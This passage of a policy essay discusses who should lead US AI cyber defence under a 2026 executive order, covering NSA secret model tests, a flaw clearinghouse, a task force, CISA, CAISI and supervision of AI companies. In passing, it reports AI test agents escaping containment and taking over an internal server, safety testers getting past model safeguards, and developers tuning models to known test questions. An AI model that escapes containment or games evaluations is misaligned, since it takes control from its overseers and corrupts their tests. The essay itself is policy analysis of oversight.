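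As with stolen secrets, the public knows only about the containment failures that someone detected and disclosed. AISI and the companies have now searched their old records for such failures, which makes them look worse than an organisation that never checked. The NSA tests frontier models in secret, so nobody outside the government can tell whether its AI agents have stayed contained.

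## Who should lead AI cyber defence

The United States has not put any one body in charge of AI cyber defence. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, divides the work among several agencies and asks companies to help voluntarily.

### Executive Order 14409

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main tasks are below, with due dates from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

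| Task | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen military and intelligence networks | The Pentagon and a committee on national security systems | 2 July |
| Issue binding instructions for civilian agencies' networks, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get AI tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Build secret tests of models' hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
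| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | The NSA's director | No separate date |
| Design a voluntary scheme for early access to those models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

The agencies must consult the National Cyber Director, a White House official, at nearly every step. That office reportedly led much of the drafting but has only a few dozen staff, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

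The order's provisions on testing new models matter most to AI companies. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 31 October. It can ask the government whether the model is covered, which depends on how well the model does on the secret hacking tests. If the NSA's director decides that it is, the company can let officials examine it from 1 October. The company and the officials can also jointly choose the "trusted partners", such as those banks, that get the model early. The 30-day examination period ends when these partners receive the model, and the order sets no date for public release.

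The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before deciding. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, a consulting role in designing the tests but doesn't name it for this final decision.

The NSA can test a company's model and label it as covered even if the company stays out of the scheme. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, complained that companies can neither see nor contest the test behind the label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate".

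An earlier draft was apparently stricter. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he feared it would slow American companies down. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 let companies comply without delaying new models. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that the only change was to cut the deadline for setting up the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who had seen a draft, told Bessent that it had been "stronger than strictly voluntary".

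### How voluntary the scheme is

The order rules out a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a de facto licence, because every developer has seen what can happen to a company that displeases the administration.

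The Center is a left-leaning think tank with little sympathy for Trump, but its argument is hard to dismiss. The limited release does not seem to have been OpenAI's free choice, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a president deciding such cases alone and in secret.

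Officials finished the voluntary scheme in early August but were still keeping it secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it. The White House has told developers that the scheme excludes open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That is a large gap, since anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. A 30-day preview would be of little use for a Chinese model that is already public, but an American developer could show officials an open-weight model before releasing it.

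### The clearinghouse

The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It is meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans for flaws, to check that reported flaws are real, and to decide which ones to fix first. A senior official told CNN that engineers from industry and government do this work together (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The White House would not name the companies involved.

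These aims are sensible because Anthropic's Project Glasswing had the same problems with duplicate reports and slow repairs. But a clearinghouse can't write patches for volunteers who have no time to read them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help with deciding what to fix first. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in 2027.

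The Treasury is an odd choice on technical grounds, but it knows the banks, which are obvious targets. A source in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says Bessent also has the trust of companies and infrastructure operators. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him, although he doesn't oversee AI testing. The administration seems to have chosen a leader companies would talk to and left the technical work to others.

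### The October task force

On 4 October Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and Scott Kupor of OPM, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The force must report to the president within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

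*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The task force will coordinate with CISA's parent department, among others, so the agency may still have some say. But the task force will examine threats to energy, transport, water and emergency services, and CISA's main job is helping infrastructure operators defend themselves.

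Clayton is a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. He helped set up his law firm's cyber security practice but has never been an AI researcher, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* That isn't necessarily a fault, because the head of a task force needs to get powerful people to cooperate and to know when an expert is bluffing, and a former financial regulator may be good at both. But the task force therefore depends on other people for its technical judgement.

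### The companies in the lead

The administration seems to think that companies should lead and the government should support them. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force will rely mainly on industry to manage risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Bessent said in October that "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility", as quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*.

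The best argument for letting companies lead is speed. Anthropic had Glasswing running 14 weeks before the White House announced Gold Eagle, and Glasswing's partners included the companies that maintain much of the world's software. A developer can change a model's safeguards in a day, while a federal rule can take years. The engineers who would carry out any instruction already work for the companies, so putting officials in charge of them might only add delay.

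Warner replies that a purely voluntary system puts the banks and national security at risk. A voluntary system works for companies that want to take part, but careless companies are the least likely to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The summer's containment failures are another reason for doubt, because OpenAI had skilled staff and received three warnings but still continued its tests.

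### The NSA in the lead

Under the order, the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to need special treatment. The case for this rests on the agency's knowledge of foreign hackers. It has been trying out Mythos by testing the defences of American military networks and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. A tester who knows how those countries' networks work can judge better than a company whether a model's new capability would matter in a real conflict.

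The agency can also combine evidence from several victims. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale by training on the models' answers. Each AI company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service. A government body can compare accounts across companies and add intelligence about who is behind them. Rival companies may also be more willing to share evidence with it than with one another.

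Secrecy is the main objection. Merve Hickok, who runs the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that the order leaves the public unable to check how the NSA uses its power. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), she notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. Even security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure may not learn how a model scored. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts can review their decisions.

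Hickok herself answers that enemies could use published tests to work out which attacks the government can detect. Secret tests are also harder to cheat, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 suggest.

Both are good reasons to hide the test questions, but much weaker reasons to hide how long a review can last, who qualifies as a trusted partner or how a company can appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes separating the rules from the tests. For decades, the US government has published export limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keeping the tests classified.

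A public limit could be based on the amount of computing used in training. A draft bill in Congress uses 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about 6.7 × 10^24, which is below both. A developer can calculate the amount before training starts. But De Mooy points out that a little extra training can greatly change what a model can do, and that better methods steadily reduce the computing needed. She would therefore use the limit only to decide which models to examine more closely.

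She also wants a maximum length for each review, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific law. Roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model that finds flaws is valuable, so a secret list of recipients can enrich some companies and leave their competitors exposed.

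Secrecy also makes it harder to convince foreign governments. Hickok expects few of them to trust the NSA's word that an AI system is safe. NIST faced the same difficulty when it chose AES, and an open contest gave outsiders a reason to trust the result. An AI review can't be as open, because disclosing a working attack on a power grid is more dangerous than disclosing a flaw in a cipher, but publishing the review's rules would still help.

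### A civilian agency in the lead

Some members of both parties want a stronger CISA. Don Bacon, the Republican who chairs a House cyber subcommittee, said Congress should expand the agency instead of cutting it. The Democrat James Walkinshaw said CISA mattered most to local governments and small infrastructure operators, which can't withstand a hostile state on their own, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, has called for wider powers for the agency to work with AI, cloud and security companies, according to Glavcom's *Axios*, a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report.

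Helping small infrastructure operators is a suitable job for a civilian agency. A rural water company is unlikely to contact the NSA, and an AI company won't earn much by helping it. CISA already has the job of supporting such operators, and the order directs it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

CISA's present condition is the problem. In February, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* quoted people who had worked for or with the agency calling it "decimated" and "amateur hour". Some organisations that used to ask it for help had turned to consultants and industry alliances instead. The administration has since changed course. The White House says that CISA has added more than 200 people to important roles and expects over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's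 *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Together they would replace about 60% of the roughly 1,000 people who left, but not the working relationships that experienced staff had with utilities' security chiefs. About 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for clearances in September.

CAISI is the other civilian candidate, at least for testing models. Hickok thinks the president should have built a public evaluation standard on CAISI's existing work. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also prefers CAISI, but because it fears that any compulsory checkpoint, however well meant, will become a political weapon for a later administration. It cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier for companies to share their most novel models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The White House has meanwhile reduced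 CAISI's public role.

Britain's system is close to the civilian arrangement. AISI tests the models, and the NCSC advises on defence. In April, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI, a civilian institute. In the United States, by contrast, the NSA now decides which models matter, and the civilian testers have a smaller role. The British system lets AISI publish much of what it finds while specialists with security clearances work nearby. It isn't purely civilian, though, since the NCSC is part of GCHQ and a former GCHQ official ran AISI for much of 2026.

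### A state-run project

A more drastic proposal is for the state to take over the development of the most powerful models, so that the same body builds and protects them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would be running some form of this project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the leading companies' researchers brought together at a secure site, under an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with its big contractors than to outright nationalisation.

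His argument is mostly about authority and security. He thinks that if AI becomes decisive in war, no private chief executive should control it, and no start-up can keep it from Chinese spies. His point about security has held up fairly well, since Anthropic itself says it can't stop the most capable states. A single secure site would also suit the intelligence agencies, which are used to protecting secrets that few people need to see.

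In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), the research nonprofit Forethought argued tentatively against merging the Western projects into one. A merger might end the race among them but speed up the race with China. It could also improve security while giving China a stronger reason to attack. Forethought's main objection was that a merger would concentrate power. When there are several companies, a government that misuses one model faces others it doesn't control, and each company has rivals who can expose its mistakes. Whoever controlled a single merged project would face almost no rival of similar power.

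Moving the best AI researchers to a closed site, as proposed, would protect the model but make it harder for software maintainers to use it for cyber defence. Flaws are spread across thousands of programs, and the people who can repair them work for thousands of organisations. The government can also get much of the security benefit without taking ownership. A presidential memorandum of 5 June tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support.

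### A reserve of outside experts

The Institute for Law & AI focuses instead on the problem that officials will have to handle an AI emergency whether or not they have the experts. It proposes a reserve of vetted specialists who would assist officials while leaving them in charge. The agency would then not have to continually outbid AI companies for staff, or vet specialists during a crisis.

A reserve of AI specialists would work best when the emergency is outside the reservists' own employers. If someone stole Anthropic's model weights, Anthropic would need its own staff, who know the most about them. Reservists from OpenAI would know the field, but they would be examining a competitor's systems, and many would own shares in their employer. A reserve drawn partly from universities and nonprofits would have fewer of these conflicts but less experience with the largest models. The government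 would also have to decide which agency may call up reservists.

### From having the experts to being in charge

Most of the people who are best at finding flaws, testing patches and adjusting a model's safeguards work for companies, and they should do that work. But their expertise is a reason for companies to lead cyber defence only if leading it is mainly a technical job. Somebody also has to decide which hospitals get help first, whether a model is too dangerous to sell, and whether to accuse a foreign government of an attack, and skill at finding flaws doesn't qualify anyone to make those decisions.

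Companies own most of the software and many of the networks that need defending, which seems to favour having them lead. But the companies with the best AI experts are mostly not the ones that own the power stations, banks and hospitals. Anthropic has no more right than the NSA to install a patch on a hospital's computers. The small operators named in the order have no AI experts and little money, so "industry should lead" would mean something quite different for a community bank than for Google.

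Legal authority is less evenly divided. Only the government can prosecute hackers, break into foreign networks or impose sanctions, and the order tells prosecutors to give priority to crimes in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. But its authority over developers is incomplete. De Mooy writes that the only statute that lets it force a company to hand over a model for testing is the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory licensing scheme that lacked plausible backing from Congress. Yet export controls were enough to get two of the world's best models switched off. Inspecting a model should be easier for the government than stopping one, but in practice it is harder.

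The state also has an advantage in secret intelligence, but sharing it is a separate skill. Water plant operators cannot act on a warning that never leaves classified channels. This is one reason to have a civilian body alongside the NSA, even if the NSA knows more.

In principle, government has the advantage of being accountable to voters, who can remove a president but not the chief executive of OpenAI. That advantage shrinks when the government acts in secret, because voters can't judge decisions they don't know about. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly treats its own party as a trusted partner and gives it a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nothing in the order would prevent it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, makes the related complaint that the October task force has no durable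 strategy backed by authority from Congress.

Every company in this debate has a financial stake in who leads AI cyber defence. AI developers sell both the models that make attacks easier and the tools that defend against them. Security firms sell more when people are frightened. Sacks praised the shorter review because it would not delay new models, which is also what companies with products to launch want. These interests don't make the companies wrong, and a firm whose own network is under attack has good reason to defend it well. The problem is harm to others, because a developer earns revenue from releasing a model early, while the resulting attack may hit a hospital.

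Agencies have interests too. The NSA both defends networks and breaks into them, so it may want to use a flaw that everyone else wants repaired. The order gives it a part in the clearinghouse but doesn't specify whether it may keep a reported flaw for spying. After EternalBlue, software companies could reasonably want a written rule on this before they submit lists of unrepaired flaws. The Congressional Research Service adds that a federal store of sensitive details about models and threats would attract attackers. Attackers have already stolen files from OPM.

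### Supervising people who know more

If government is given the authority, it will have to supervise companies that employ most of the experts. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacks the companies' staff, technical skill and computing power for rigorous testing. If that gap is too wide, officials will end up accepting whatever the companies tell them.

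Checking work is often easier than doing it, though. A supervisor that couldn't have found a flaw can still rerun an attack that proves it exists. AISI can't build a frontier model, but it has repeatedly found ways past the safeguards of companies that can. It can do this because the companies give it access. A supervisor with much less skill than AISI but a legal right to see the records might achieve more than a highly skilled one without that right.

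Clayton has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Bank examiners are rarely better at trading than the traders, but the law lets them read the bank's books and order changes. But supervisors had those powers before the 2008 financial crisis and still relied heavily on the banks' own estimates of risk. An AI supervisor would be similarly tempted to rely on a company's own safety tests, so it needs enough skilled staff to run some tests itself and to notice when a company's results look too good.

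Some useful supervision takes little technical skill. The October task force is reportedly considering whether to require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report in early July 2026 that its test agents had taken over an internal server. An official could then have asked why the tests were starting again the next day, even without knowing how to train a model.
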